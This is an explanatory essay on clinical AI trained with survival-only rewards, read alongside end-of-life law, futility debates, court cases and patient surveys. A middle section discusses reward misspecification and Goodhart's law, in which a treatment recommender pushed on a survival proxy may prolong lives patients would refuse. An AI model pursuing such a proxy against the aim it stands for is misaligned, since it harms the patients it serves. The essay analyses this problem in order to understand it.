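# Survival as the goal of clinical AI, and what medicine learned from futile treatment

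## Life-sustaining treatment, futility and how a clinical AI gets its goal

A treatment is life-sustaining if the patient would probably die soon without it. Common forms are ventilators, which move air in and out of the lungs; dialysis, which does the work of failed kidneys; and vasopressors, drugs that maintain blood pressure. Such treatment can keep a patient alive until the body recovers. It can also prolong a life the patient would not have wanted, and doctors, families and courts have long disagreed about when to stop it. Researchers now train computer programs to advise on some of these treatments, often by rewarding the programs only for the patient's survival.

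*Culture, ethics and clinical practice for intensivists managing end of life care* (Ueno, Modra and Warrillow, 2026) presents a case, "hypothetical (but typical)" of Australian intensive care, in which a patient could survive into a life he did not want. Mr A is 70 and frail, with advanced chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting obstruction of the airways. Pneumonia has sent him into septic shock, in which an infection drives blood pressure so low that fluids alone cannot restore it. On his tenth day he is still getting worse, despite antibiotics, vasopressors and a ventilator. He is at high risk of dying, and at best he faces a long recovery that ends in a nursing home. His family remember him saying repeatedly that he did not want to go to one, let alone live dependent on machines.

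His daughter, joining the discussion from overseas, asks the team to continue treatment and perform a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe that allows longer ventilation. The doctors conclude that more ventilation does not fit his values. At another meeting, his daughter comes to agree. The team remove the breathing tube and stop the vasopressors, and Mr A dies with his family present. The hospital counts his death in its mortality figures like any other.

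### Who decides

Under the American Medical Association (AMA) code of ethics, a patient who can still make decisions may decline any intervention, or have it stopped, even if death will follow and even if the patient is not terminally ill. According to the AMA's *Withholding or withdrawing life sustaining treatment*, there is also no ethical difference between never starting a treatment and withdrawing it (stopping it in the expectation that the patient will die). A team can therefore start a ventilator when it is unsure of the outcome, agree on a date to judge the result, and stop if the treatment has not met the patient's goals.

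Most patients as ill as Mr A cannot speak for themselves, so someone else, called a surrogate, decides for them. Ueno and colleagues explain that in most of Australia, surrogates are now meant to make the decision they believe the patient would have made, whereas older laws relied on the patient's "best interest". The difference is easy to miss at a bedside, and Mr A's daughter began by asking for what she wanted for her father. The test is different in the United Kingdom, where the General Medical Council (GMC) regulates doctors. Under its guidance, *Treatment and care towards the end of life*, a legally appointed proxy chooses the option "of overall benefit", and in some cases the doctor has to make that judgment.

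In an advance directive, people record, while they can still decide, what treatment they would want or who should decide for them. The National Cancer Institute's *Advance Directives*, a guide for US patients, describes two types. A living will covers matters such as ventilators, dialysis and tube feeding, and a durable power of attorney for health care names the surrogate. A do-not-resuscitate order is narrower and tells staff not to try to restart the heart or breathing. If the record has no such order, the AMA's *Orders not to attempt resuscitation* advises staff to attempt resuscitation if it is medically appropriate.

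None of this reliably establishes what the patient wants. Most critically ill patients in Australian hospitals have no documented directive. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which surrogates misjudged the patient's preferences in a third to a half of cases, and other research in which only about 70% of patients had stable preferences about end-of-life care.

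### Three meanings of futility

Clinicians call a treatment futile when it cannot achieve its aim, but they also use the word more widely, and its definition is disputed. Physiological futility means the treatment cannot have its intended effect on the body. *Medical futility and its challenges* gives the example of resuscitation after the heart muscle has ruptured. Quantitative futility means success is too unlikely to justify trying, and *The ethics of blood stewardship and quantitative futility assessments* mentions cut-offs such as a 90% or 95% likelihood of death. Qualitative futility means the treatment may well work but leave the patient in a state not worth having. Prince and colleagues give the example of bowel surgery on a permanently unconscious patient.

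Mr A's ventilator was not physiologically futile, since it was moving air. His chance of survival was poor, though nobody put it at zero. The deciding factor was the kind of life treatment could give him, which a doctor cannot judge from a monitor. In such cases, many clinicians now avoid the word "futile" and speak of "potentially inappropriate" treatment, meaning treatment that might achieve what the patient or family wants but that clinicians think is ethically unjustified.

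### Predicting death and recommending treatment

Two kinds of clinical AI bear on such decisions. A mortality predictor estimates a patient's chance of dying within a set time but does not recommend treatment. A treatment recommender proposes an action, such as a dose. *The Technologies, Applicability, and Trade-Offs of AI in Palliative Care*, a review of AI for older adults, found mostly prediction and identification tools, with little work on tailoring care to patients' values.

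A program that predicts outcomes well may still give bad advice. Patients on high doses of vasopressors die more often than patients on low doses, largely because they were sicker to begin with. A program can therefore correctly use a high dose as a sign of danger when predicting death. But a program that treated this correlation as causal would recommend cutting the dose, which might kill the patient. To recommend anything, a program needs an estimate of what would change if the doctor acted differently. *AI as an intervention* stresses that this is a question of causal inference.

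Many treatment recommenders use reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. The AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London, recommends how much fluid and vasopressor to give a patient over the next four hours. If it were used for Mr A, the state would be a summary of his condition, including his blood pressure, laboratory results and age, and the action would be the dose. Four hours later he would be in a new state, and the program would choose again. The reward is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and the policy is the finished rule that gives an action for every state.

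To find a good policy, the program estimates the value of each action in each state:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here s is the state, a is the action and E is the expected value. The rewards at later steps are r₁, r₂ and so on, assuming the program follows its policy from then on. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for slightly less. In each state, the policy picks the action with the highest Q. Researchers can't let a half-trained program experiment on dying patients, so it learns from the records of past patients. They then use records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way to estimate how the program would have performed, a method called off-policy evaluation.

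The reward, r, sets the program's entire goal. Under a survival-only reward, r is 1 if the patient leaves the hospital alive and 0 at every other point. With γ set to 1, Q is the chance of survival. Suppose, with invented figures, that a higher dose gives Mr A a 30% chance of leaving alive, always for a nursing home, while a lower dose gives him a 25% chance of leaving alive, including a 10% chance of going home. A survival-only policy that has learned correctly picks the higher dose. If the reward counted only outcomes Mr A said he would accept, here going home, the higher dose would score 0 and the lower dose 0.10, so the same algorithm would pick the lower dose.

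A real system shows how much designers decide in advance. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, described each patient by 40 features and let their program choose among 18 combinations of three ventilator settings. The largest reward was for survival to discharge, with smaller rewards along the way for keeping blood oxygen and blood pressure in range. The reward did not distinguish between a survivor who walked out and one who left for permanent care. None of the 18 actions was to stop the ventilator. The researchers also excluded patients ventilated for more than two weeks, for whom the question of stopping is most likely to arise.

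### Why designers choose death as the outcome

Designers have sensible reasons for making survival the goal. Liu and colleagues call mortality "a definitive measure of success" because intensive care exists to save lives. Death also matters to nearly everyone, hospitals routinely record it, and observers rarely disagree about whether it has happened. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) still lists a reward for survival alone among the widely used baselines in its field. Other designers add intermediate rewards but keep them small. *DeepEN* (2025), a system that advises on tube feeding in intensive care, achieved its largest estimated fall in mortality when the intermediate rewards typically came to about a fifth of the final reward for survival.

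Clinical trials set the precedent for using survival as the goal. During the COVID-19 pandemic, *The need to implement non-industry COVID-19 clinical trials in non-high-income countries* recommended death as the single primary outcome, partly because it was the easiest outcome for exhausted staff to record. Recording functional outcome, or what a survivor can do, takes more work. In *Individualizing endpoints in randomized clinical trials to better inform individual patient care*, Iwashyna and Deane (2016) planned to count deaths in a feeding trial at 90 days. To learn how the survivors were living, they proposed contacting them at 180 days and asking employed people about their hours at work and nursing home residents about their independence in daily tasks. They also cite evidence that seriously ill patients give physical function and mental capacity at least as much weight as survival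 when making decisions. Health economists try to combine length and quality of life in the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life multiplied by a weight for its quality.

Whether a patient dies is also a noisy signal for training a clinical AI. *medR* (2026) objects that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best.

### When a stand-in replaces the aim

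Survival in these systems is a proxy for an aim that is harder to measure. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* describes an earlier proxy that failed in medicine. Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that used patients' future health costs as a proxy for how ill they were. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program scored Black patients' needs as lower, and could have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

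*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a review of AI training, defines a reward as misspecified when it does not rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective. A survival-only reward ranks outcomes correctly for a patient who would take any survival over death, but not for Mr A, who ranked death above life on machines.

Many patients who survive intensive care are glad of it, so a modest push for survival mostly helps people by their own standards. This can hide the difference between survival, which is the proxy, and the aim of helping patients by those standards. With a harder push, further gains in survival may come from cases where the proxy and the aim disagree. This is Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) works out how bad this can get in a mathematical model of a proxy and a true goal. The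 outcome depends on how often the error in the proxy takes extreme values. If extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme values of the goal, selecting ever higher proxy scores stops improving the goal and, in the worst case, makes it decline. The result is general, and whether it applies to intensive care is an empirical question.

Removing survival from the reward does not solve the problem. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) trained two policies on 47,144 intensive care stays, one to reduce pain and the other to reduce both pain and deaths after discharge. Mortality was higher when doctors' actual doses were closer to the pain-only policy (a correlation of 0.119) and lower when they were closer to the joint policy (−0.316). These are correlations in old records, and differences in how sick patients were may explain part of them,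 but they suggest that comfort, like survival, is only a proxy.

### Two ways to be wrong

Doctors can prolong a life the patient would refuse or stop treatment the patient would want, and both errors can occur among patients with the same diagnosis. Huttmann, Magnet and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of life and life satisfaction are severely impaired*, visited 25 people in Germany who had left intensive care but still depended on a ventilator through a tracheostomy. They asked each person whether they would choose the tracheostomy again if the alternative were death. Eight would have refused it. Among the 14 with COPD, Mr A's disease, six would have refused and eight would not, so either ventilating all 14 or letting them all die would have gone against what some of them said they wanted. The sample is tiny and leaves out those who died before the interviews, so the proportions may not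 hold elsewhere.

Some people want life prolonged in any condition. *Surrogate Wars* quotes the reasoning that if another moment of life has infinite value, even a vanishingly small chance of success makes treatment rational. People who reject this view may still worry about stopping treatment too soon. *Disability, Quality of Life, and Vitalism in End-of-Life Care* points out that a person can believe some states are worse than death and still think clinicians set the bar for an acceptable life too high for many disabled people.

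In a survey reported in *Physician perspectives and compliance with patient advance directives*, 52% of the physicians saw less legal risk in keeping someone alive against their wishes than in mistakenly failing to resuscitate. A reward based only on survival favors keeping patients alive even more strongly, because it scores an unwanted survival as a full success. Mortality predictors create the opposite risk. A team may withdraw treatment because a model predicted death, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the prediction.

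The evidence on both errors starts with people and includes court cases, surveys and hospital records of what patients want, trials in which more patients survived with severe disability, and the behavior of surgeons who are judged by their patients' death rates. The evidence on AI comes from experiments with different rewards, hospitals that already use predictions of death, and attempts to estimate what a patient who cannot communicate would choose.

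## Court cases and arguments over when treatment may stop

Until the mid-1970s, American courts heard few cases about refusing treatment, and most involved patients with religious objections. Ventilators and tube feeding then made it possible to keep people alive for years without consciousness. The Supreme Court of Missouri later counted 54 reported decisions on life-sustaining treatment between 1976 and 1988. In the best-known early cases, families wanted to stop treatment and hospitals or states resisted. By 1991, a hospital was in court because it wanted to stop treatment against the family's wishes.

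### Families who wanted treatment to stop

On the night of April 15, 1975, Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in New Jersey, stopped breathing at least twice, for 15 minutes each time, and her doctors never learned why. She survived in a persistent vegetative state, in which a person has cycles of sleep and waking but no awareness, and she needed a ventilator. Her father, Joseph, asked a court to make him her guardian, with the power to have the ventilator stopped. Her doctors, the hospital, the county prosecutor, the state and the guardian the court had appointed to represent her all opposed him, and the trial judge refused his request.

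The Supreme Court of New Jersey, in *In re Quinlan* (1976), ruled for Karen Quinlan's father. The judges reasoned that if Karen could have woken briefly and understood her condition, the constitutional right of privacy would have let her refuse the ventilator. They held that the state's interest in preserving her life weakens as treatment becomes more invasive and the chance of recovery falls. They gave little weight to Karen's remarks to friends about not wanting such treatment, which they called "remote and impersonal", and instead let her guardian and family judge what she would have chosen. The judges thought society should accept a family's decision to stop, since most people would choose the same for themselves.

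The court's test was whether Karen's mind could recover. If her doctors saw no reasonable possibility of her returning to a "cognitive, sapient state", and a hospital ethics committee agreed, they could turn off the ventilator without anyone involved being liable. The judges took the idea of a committee from Karen Teel, a pediatrician who wanted doctors to share ethical decisions with social workers, lawyers and theologians. But the court required its committee to confirm a prognosis, which is a medical question. The judges thought that bringing every such decision to court would be "impossibly cumbersome".

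The prognosis was only partly right. Experts had testified that Quinlan would probably die soon after the ventilator stopped. Her doctors weaned her from it in 1976, but she lived another nine years, breathing on her own and fed through a tube. She never regained awareness.

Nancy Cruzan lost control of her car in Missouri in January 1983, and her brain went without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes. She too entered a persistent vegetative state, but she could breathe without a machine from the start. Medical experts thought she could live another thirty years with a feeding tube. Her parents asked the hospital to stop the feeding, but the staff refused without a court's approval. A trial judge approved the request, relying on a serious conversation in which Cruzan had told a housemate that she would not want to live unless she could live "at least halfway normally". The Supreme Court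 of Missouri reversed the decision because it found the housemate's evidence unreliable.

In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Missouri ruling by five votes to four. The majority assumed, for this case, that a patient able to decide has a constitutional right to refuse food and water supplied by tube. It held that when a patient cannot decide, a state may require "clear and convincing" evidence of the patient's own wishes, a stricter standard than "more likely than not", and may refuse to accept the family's judgment instead. States remained free to set easier rules, so Gostin and Weir (1991), in *Life and Death Choices after Cruzan*, turned to state case law to work out what was lawful.

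The majority defended the strict standard by arguing that a mistaken decision to continue treatment may still be corrected if new evidence or a medical advance appears, but a mistaken decision to stop cannot be corrected once the patient dies. Justice Brennan, dissenting, replied that either mistake is irrevocable for the patient. He argued that years of unwanted treatment prolong a "degraded existence" and the family's suffering and distort the memory the patient leaves behind, and that stopping later cannot undo this harm. He also objected that Missouri required strong proof for stopping treatment and none for continuing it.

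A short calculation makes the disagreement clearer. Let p be the probability that the patient would refuse the treatment, W the harm of stopping treatment the patient would want, and C the harm of continuing treatment the patient would refuse. Stopping has the lower expected harm when (1 − p)W is less than pC, which means when

p > W / (W + C)

If wrongly stopping treatment and wrongly continuing it are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly stopping is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75%. Courts do not attach a number to "clear and convincing", but the majority's argument implies that wrongly stopping is much worse than wrongly continuing. Brennan thought wrongly continuing was far worse than the majority allowed, and that the state had no right to favor one answer over the other. A survival-only reward in effect treats wrongly continuing as harmless, which raises the threshold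 to 100%, so no evidence about the patient's wishes can justify stopping.

Brennan had called the discovery of new evidence "more hypothetical than plausible". Within months, former co-workers came forward who remembered Cruzan talking about such a life. Time's *Life And Death* reported that a Missouri judge then allowed her family to stop the feeding, and that she died 12 days later. The majority was therefore right that a court could correct the error, but by then almost eight years had passed since the accident.

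### Hospitals that wanted treatment to stop

Helga Wanglie, a retired schoolteacher in her eighties, arrived at Hennepin County Medical Center in Minneapolis on January 1, 1990, short of breath from a chronic lung disease. Doctors put her on a ventilator. According to Steven Miles, a physician and the hospital's ethics consultant, she could still recognize her family and sometimes acknowledged discomfort. In May, after she had moved to a hospital for chronic care, her heart stopped during an attempt to wean her from the ventilator. Staff resuscitated her, but she remained unconscious. When a physician at another hospital suggested that the family consider withdrawing treatment, they moved her back to Hennepin County.

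The doctors there also came to believe treatment should stop, but her husband of 53 years, Oliver, refused. He told *Time* that his wife had firmly believed only God should make such a decision. Insurance covered nearly all of her care, so money was not the issue. The staff found the work hard. Colen (1991), in *In Minn., New Ethical Ripple*, interviewed her primary nurse, who had dreams about her and on some nights asked not to look after her.

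In February 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the hospital asked the county court to remove Helga Wanglie's family from her medical decisions and appoint an outside conservator to decide about her ventilator. That July, the judge instead chose her husband, Oliver, as her guardian because he was best placed to represent her views. The judge did not rule on whether the ventilator was futile or whether doctors could refuse to provide it. Helga Wanglie died three days after her husband was appointed.

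Wanglie and Cruzan were in the same condition, but their families reported opposite wishes. A rule of always continuing or always stopping treatment for unconscious patients would have gone against one woman's reported wishes. Both courts instead asked who could best speak for the patient, although Missouri required much stronger evidence before accepting the family's account.

Leaving the decision entirely to families is a problem because other people have to carry it out. The Center for Practical Bioethics, in *The Case of Helga Wanglie*, argued that doctors are moral agents too, and that a court should not force them to give treatment they believe is wrong. As a compromise, it proposed that the hospital look for another provider for a reasonable time and, if none would take Wanglie, wean her from the ventilator. Texas later wrote a similar idea into law.

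The case of Baby K further tested what doctors must provide. She was born in Virginia in 1992 with anencephaly, which meant that most of her brain was missing and she could never become conscious. Most babies with the condition die within days. Her mother, who believed that all human life has value, insisted on a ventilator whenever she had trouble breathing. After Baby K moved to a nursing home and returned to the hospital several times in respiratory distress, the hospital asked a federal court to declare that it could offer warmth, food and water but withhold the ventilator.

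In 1994, a federal appeals court ruled two to one against the hospital in the case of Baby K, who died in 1995. The Emergency Medical Treatment and Active Labor Act requires a hospital with an emergency department to stabilize anyone who arrives with an emergency condition. Baby K's emergency was her failure to breathe, which a ventilator would stabilize. The majority found no exception in the act for treatment that doctors consider inappropriate, and said that only Congress could add one.

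The judges in the Baby K case interpreted a law Congress had passed to stop hospitals from turning away emergency patients, and did not decide whether ventilating her was good medicine. In 1996 the same court held that this law covers immediate emergency treatment, not a hospital's long-term care of a patient it has admitted. Families who wanted treatment to continue had won both earlier cases, but neither court had said when, if ever, a doctor may call treatment futile and stop.

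### Trying to define futility

Doctors and philosophers were trying to define futile treatment at the same time. In *Medical Futility* (1990), Lawrence Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen proposed a definition with two parts. Under the quantitative part, doctors should regard a treatment as futile if it had been useless in the last 100 cases, whether they knew this from their own experience, from colleagues or from published data. Under the qualitative part, they should regard it as futile if it merely preserved permanent unconsciousness or could not end a patient's total dependence on intensive care.

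A run of 100 failures does not rule out occasional success. If a treatment works with probability q, the probability of no success in n independent cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest success rate that remains plausible is the value of q that makes this probability 5%. For n = 100, that is just under 3%. Statisticians approximate it as 3/n, often called the rule of three. After 100 failures in a row, a doctor can therefore be reasonably confident that the treatment works less than 3% of the time. But a treatment that saves one patient in a hundred would still produce such a run more than a third of the time.

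More cases would narrow the range slowly. Ruling out a success rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 consecutive failures, and ruling out one above 0.01% takes about 30,000. Few doctors will see even 100 patients who closely resemble their current one. Including less similar patients increases the count but makes the record less informative about this patient. The calculation also assumes that doctors gave the treatment a fair trial each time. If they stopped early because they expected it to fail, the failures are weaker evidence that it doesn't work. The same problem affects computer predictions of death.

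Knowing a treatment's exact success rate doesn't settle how low a rate is too low to justify treatment. Schneiderman and his co-authors accepted that they had to choose a threshold, and compared it to the conventional cut-offs that researchers use in statistics. Prince and colleagues call such thresholds arbitrary, whether set at 1% or 0.01%, and point out that a patient facing certain death may reasonably want a treatment with a very small chance of success. A patient who would spend those last days in pain may reasonably refuse it.

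The qualitative part of the definition would have settled all four court cases in favor of stopping. The three authors defended it on the grounds that medicine aims to benefit the patient as a person. A ventilator can affect the lungs of someone who will never be conscious, but in their view the person cannot experience this as a benefit. Oliver Wanglie would have replied that his wife thought being alive was itself the benefit. They cannot use the definition to refute him, because it assumes that a benefit must be experienced, which is what he disputed.

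Robert Truog, Allan Brett and Joel Frader pressed this objection in *The Problem with Futility* (1992). They observed that Helga Wanglie's ventilator was doing what her family wanted it to do, so the disagreement was about the goal of treatment. By calling the ventilator futile, doctors could present a judgment about what kind of life is worth having as a medical finding. Numerical cut-offs also involved a value judgment, since choosing one means deciding which chances are worth taking. They also wanted doctors to discuss scarce resources openly. They accepted that doctors need not provide a treatment that cannot have its intended effect on the body, but thought doctors should stop using the word "futile" in any wider sense.

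This worry about hidden reasons persists. Prince and colleagues report that doctors sometimes tell families that nothing can be done when the real obstacle is cost. If families knew that cost was the reason, they could ask about the price, the alternatives and who else needs the bed, instead of being left with little to discuss. Families may also not believe a prediction of futility. *Clinical and Ethical Approaches to Medical Futility in End-of-Life Care* (Monsalve-Morales, Echeverri-Hoyos and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study of 50 surrogates in American intensive care units, 64% of whom distrusted doctors' predictions of futility.

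The philosopher Julian Savulescu, who co-wrote the review by Prince and colleagues, has different doubts. He argues that doctors can never guarantee that a treatment will fail completely. Since the alternative, death, is worse and certain, they should generally presume that treatment is in the patient's interest. This argument is strong if death is the worst outcome for the patient, but much weaker for someone like Mr A, who thought life on machines was worse. For him, treatment with a small chance of success also carries a large chance of the outcome he feared.

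Savulescu accepts that doctors may sometimes stop treatment. He and some others think the best reason for stopping is often fairness to other patients, who could gain more from the same staff and equipment. He and Dominic Wilkinson have suggested surveying the public to find out which decisions to withdraw treatment people would consider justifiable. That would make the standard less dependent on one doctor's values, but it would not protect a patient like Helga Wanglie, whose beliefs may be sincere, long held and unpopular.

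### The 2015 procedure for disputes

By 2015, many specialists had given up on finding a definition of futility that would settle hard cases. In *Responding to Requests for Potentially Inappropriate Treatments in Intensive Care Units* (2015), five professional societies for critical care, led by the American Thoracic Society, reserved the word "futile" for treatments that cannot achieve their intended physiological effect. They said doctors should not provide such treatments and should explain why, and they expected these cases to be rare.

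They recommended the term "potentially inappropriate" for most disputes, in which the treatment might well do what the family wants. "Inappropriate" was meant to signal that the judgment involves values as well as medical knowledge, and "potentially" that it was provisional until other people had reviewed it. The ventilators in the Wanglie and Baby K cases would fall under this term, since they were keeping both patients alive.

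The societies then set out a procedure for cases that discussion does not resolve:

1. Bring in experts, such as ethics or palliative care consultants, to help negotiate an agreement.
2. Tell the surrogate in writing how the procedure works.
3. Get a second medical opinion.
4. Have a hospital committee from several disciplines review the case.
5. Look for another institution willing to provide the treatment.
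6. Tell the surrogate how to appeal to someone outside the hospital, such as a court.
7. Carry out the decision.

Clinicians normally continue the treatment until the procedure ends. If the patient's condition does not leave enough time for every step, they should complete as many as they can, and may refuse the treatment only if they are highly certain that it is outside accepted practice.

The procedure answers part of the objection by Truog and his co-authors, because doctors have to admit that they are making a value judgment and defend it to others. But it does not specify which values the committee should apply, so two committees could follow every step correctly and reach opposite decisions about the same patient. Its fairness depends heavily on who sits on the committee and whether an appeal is realistic, since a family with a dying relative may have only days to find a lawyer.

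### The Texas law

Texas had tried to settle such disputes by law sixteen years earlier. Under the Texas Advance Directives Act of 1999, a doctor who refused a request for treatment had to take the case to an ethics or medical committee at the hospital. The family received at least 48 hours' notice of the meeting. If the committee agreed with the doctor, the hospital had to help look for another provider and continue treatment for ten days. After that, it could withdraw treatment without legal liability. A judge could extend the deadline only after finding it reasonable to expect that another doctor or hospital would provide the treatment, and had no power under this provision to decide whether the committee was right.

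Critics said that ten days was too short. Continued treatment depended largely on finding another provider, and the search could be hopeless. In 2007, a hospital in Austin wanted to stop ventilating Emilio Gonzales, a toddler with Leigh's disease, which gradually destroys the nervous system. By early April, more than 30 hospitals had refused to accept him. A judge temporarily blocked the withdrawal, and Emilio died in the hospital that May. The refusals may have confirmed his doctors' judgment of his condition, but they could equally have come from a shared professional view about which lives to prolong, or from a reluctance to take on a long and public dispute.

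Families also complained that the committee was not independent. The doctor who had refused treatment could not sit on it, but the hospital chose its members. Prince and colleagues cite the criticism that such committees merely pass the decision from one group of doctors to another, with no outside review or consistent criteria. They contrast Texas with Canada, where doctors may not withdraw potentially life-sustaining treatment on their own authority, and an independent board or the surrogate makes the final decision.

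By 2023, virtually everyone involved in end-of-life decisions was frustrated with the law, according to the Texas House Public Health Committee's *Bill Analysis*. Medical groups and patient advocates spent hundreds of hours negotiating changes. The Texas Legislature's 2023 act on advance directives then extended the ten-day period to 25 days and the notice period from 48 hours to seven days. The process now applies only to patients who cannot decide or communicate.

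Families gained the right to bring a lawyer, a doctor or an advocate to the meeting, to argue their case, and to receive in writing the committee's reasons and the names of any hospitals that refused a transfer. Neither the family nor the clinicians treating the patient may attend the committee's private deliberations. In some circumstances, doctors must perform a tracheostomy or insert a feeding tube if that would make another hospital more likely to accept the patient, and the 25 days start after the procedure.

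The largest change is to what the committee may consider. It may not judge the patient's quality of life, and it may not count a disability the patient had before admission unless the disability is medically relevant. It must consider whether the treatment would prolong dying, cause severe pain that outweighs its benefit, worsen life-threatening problems, depart from the prevailing standard of care, or go against the patient's clearly documented wishes. Under the act, decisions on these grounds do not count as judgments about quality of life.

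That rule appears to exclude the qualitative part of the 1990 definition. A Texas committee is not allowed to say that permanent unconsciousness is not worth preserving. But it may consider the prevailing standard of care, which doctors set partly through their own views about when treatment is worthwhile. The same value judgment could therefore still influence the decision without anyone stating it. The requirement for clear documentation also fails to cover patients whose families remember what they said, as Mr A's did, but have nothing in writing.

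The amendment left the committees inside the hospitals and did not expand judges' power to review their decisions. A further bill in 2025 would have exposed hospitals to civil and criminal liability for withdrawing treatment against an advance directive or a surrogate's decision. It did not get a committee hearing, which the Texas Hospital Association's *2025 End of Session Report* (2025) listed among the association's successes.

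Hospitals must now report each case to the state, which should show how often they use the process. *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (Texas Health and Human Services, 2025) lists no cases between September 1, 2023, when the amendment took effect, and the end of that year. According to *Texas Advance Directives Act* (Medical Futility Blog, 2026), later reports also show that almost no hospitals use the process. The blog offers four possible explanations: staff and families may be settling disputes by talking, families may be giving in because they know the hospital will win, doctors may be giving in to avoid a slow process and bad publicity, or hospitals may not be reporting.

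If families give in because they expect to lose, the law affects many patients without producing an official case. If doctors are the ones giving in, some patients are receiving treatment that their doctors think harms them. The state's count doesn't show which is happening. At least one hospital has recently started the process, according to *Houston Hospital Declares Father Brain Dead After Family Refuses Apnea Test*, an account of a dispute in early 2026 by the campaign group Texas Right to Life. The hospital scheduled an ethics meeting for February 6, but doctors declared the patient brain dead two days earlier.

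Older figures suggest that most disputes ended before the deadline. Robert Fine, who directed clinical ethics at the Baylor Health Care System, collected records from 16 large Texas hospitals, covering five years at eleven of them and two years at the others. The hospitals held 974 ethics consultations about futility and, in 65 of them, issued a letter agreeing with the doctor that treatment should stop. They then withdrew treatment in 27 cases, fewer than 3% of the consultations, and another 22 patients died while waiting for a transfer. The hospitals were not a random sample, and the figures leave out disputes that never reached an ethics consultant.

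### How often doctors judge treatment futile

Court cases and formal disputes are a poor guide to how common the underlying problem is, because they arise only when somebody refuses to give way. If the doctors and the family agree to continue a treatment the patient would have refused, the case never reaches a court.

For *The Frequency and Cost of Treatment Perceived to Be Futile in Critical Care* (2013), Thanh Huynh and colleagues spent three months asking 36 critical care doctors in five intensive care units of one American health system whether each of their patients was receiving futile treatment that day. The doctors assessed 1,136 patients and judged treatment futile for 123 (11%) and probably futile for another 98 (8.6%). For a further 11 patients, they judged treatment futile only on the day palliative care replaced it. A common reason for judging treatment futile was that its burdens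 greatly outweighed its benefits, which is a judgment about values as much as about medicine.

Of the 123 patients, 84 died in the hospital and another 20 died within six months. The remaining 19 were in severely compromised health at six months. The doctors clearly identified a group with very poor prospects. But they also helped decide how long treatment continued, so some of the deaths may have followed from the judgment that treatment was futile. Futile treatment took up 6.7% of the patient days the doctors assessed, at an estimated cost of $2.6 million.

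Other studies that asked different questions have found similar rates. Monsalve-Morales and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of futility and found no agreed definition. In one, 12.4% of 831 patients in Australian hospitals received treatment that the researchers classed as non-beneficial. In another, clinicians in 24 countries considered 8% of 4,018 resuscitation attempts inappropriate. The rate looks far higher when researchers count clinicians instead of patients, because a large team may treat one such patient. At an American hospital, 75.7% of 333 clinicians reported futile care. Averaging these figures would make little sense because they cover different groups and define futility differently.

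In the study by Huynh and colleagues, doctors judged the treatment of 123 patients to be futile. Some of those patients might have agreed, and others might, like Helga Wanglie, have wanted every day of treatment they received.

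## Surveys and records of what patients want

Huynh and colleagues relied on doctors to judge which treatment was futile. Patients might judge differently, so other researchers have asked seriously ill people which states they would find worse than death. A second group of studies follows patients through their last months and compares the treatment they received with the treatment they had wanted.

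### States that patients rate as worse than death

Between July 2015 and March 2016, the physician Emily Rubin and her colleagues Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern interviewed 180 patients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. All were 60 or older and had advanced cancer, heart failure or lung disease. According to The Penn Gazette, none had any limit on life-sustaining treatment in their medical records. The researchers described ten states, such as living in a nursing home, and asked the patients to rate each on a five-point scale that ran from "worse than death" through "neither better nor worse" to "much better than death".

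More than half of the patients rated six of the ten states as equal to or worse than death. The first column of figures below gives the rounded results from Daily Briefing's *What's worse than death?* (2016). The second comes from *Appraisal of Health States Worse Than Death in Patients with Acute Stroke* (2021), which used the same kind of scale with 80 people hospitalized after a stroke.

| State | Seriously ill inpatients (180) | Stroke inpatients (80) |
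|---|---|---|
| Relying on a breathing machine | about 70% | 66% |
| Bowel and bladder incontinence | about 70% | 50% |
| Unable to get out of bed | about 70% | no majority |
| Confused all the time | about 60% | 62% |
| Relying on a feeding tube | about 55% | 66% |
| Needing care around the clock | just over 50% | not asked in this form |
| Unable to communicate | not asked | 58% |

With 180 patients, chance can shift a percentage by about seven points in either direction, so the bare majority for round-the-clock care might disappear in a larger survey. The majority for the breathing machine would probably hold, because it appeared in both groups.

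Patients considered some losses bearable. Albert's *Worse than death?...Dependence* (2016) reports that fewer than 15% of Rubin's patients rated using a wheelchair, being confined to home or having constant moderate pain as equal to or worse than death. Live Science's *What's Worse Than Death?* reported that more than half thought life in a nursing home was better than death. Mr A dreaded both a nursing home and dependence on machines, but most of Rubin's patients would have shared only the second fear.

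Among the stroke patients, Black participants rated a cluster of states that included feeding tubes, breathing machines and incontinence as more acceptable than white participants did. No other characteristic the researchers tested predicted those ratings.

Rubin warned against taking the ratings literally in *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a post for CHIBE, a research center at her university. Her team had asked about one impairment at a time, so patients could imagine very different lives with it. Incontinence may be an isolated nuisance or part of a general collapse in health. People who concentrate on one feature of a situation also tend to give it too much weight, which psychologists call a focusing effect.

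A rating is also not a request to stop treatment. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients with Permanent Loss of Cognitive Capacities?* cautions that people who call a condition worse than death may not mean that doctors should let everyone in that condition die. About 70% of Rubin's patients gave a poor rating to life on a breathing machine, but none had an order on record refusing one. Some may never have discussed refusing one. Others may have been willing to use a ventilator for a week to get home, but not to live dependent on it.

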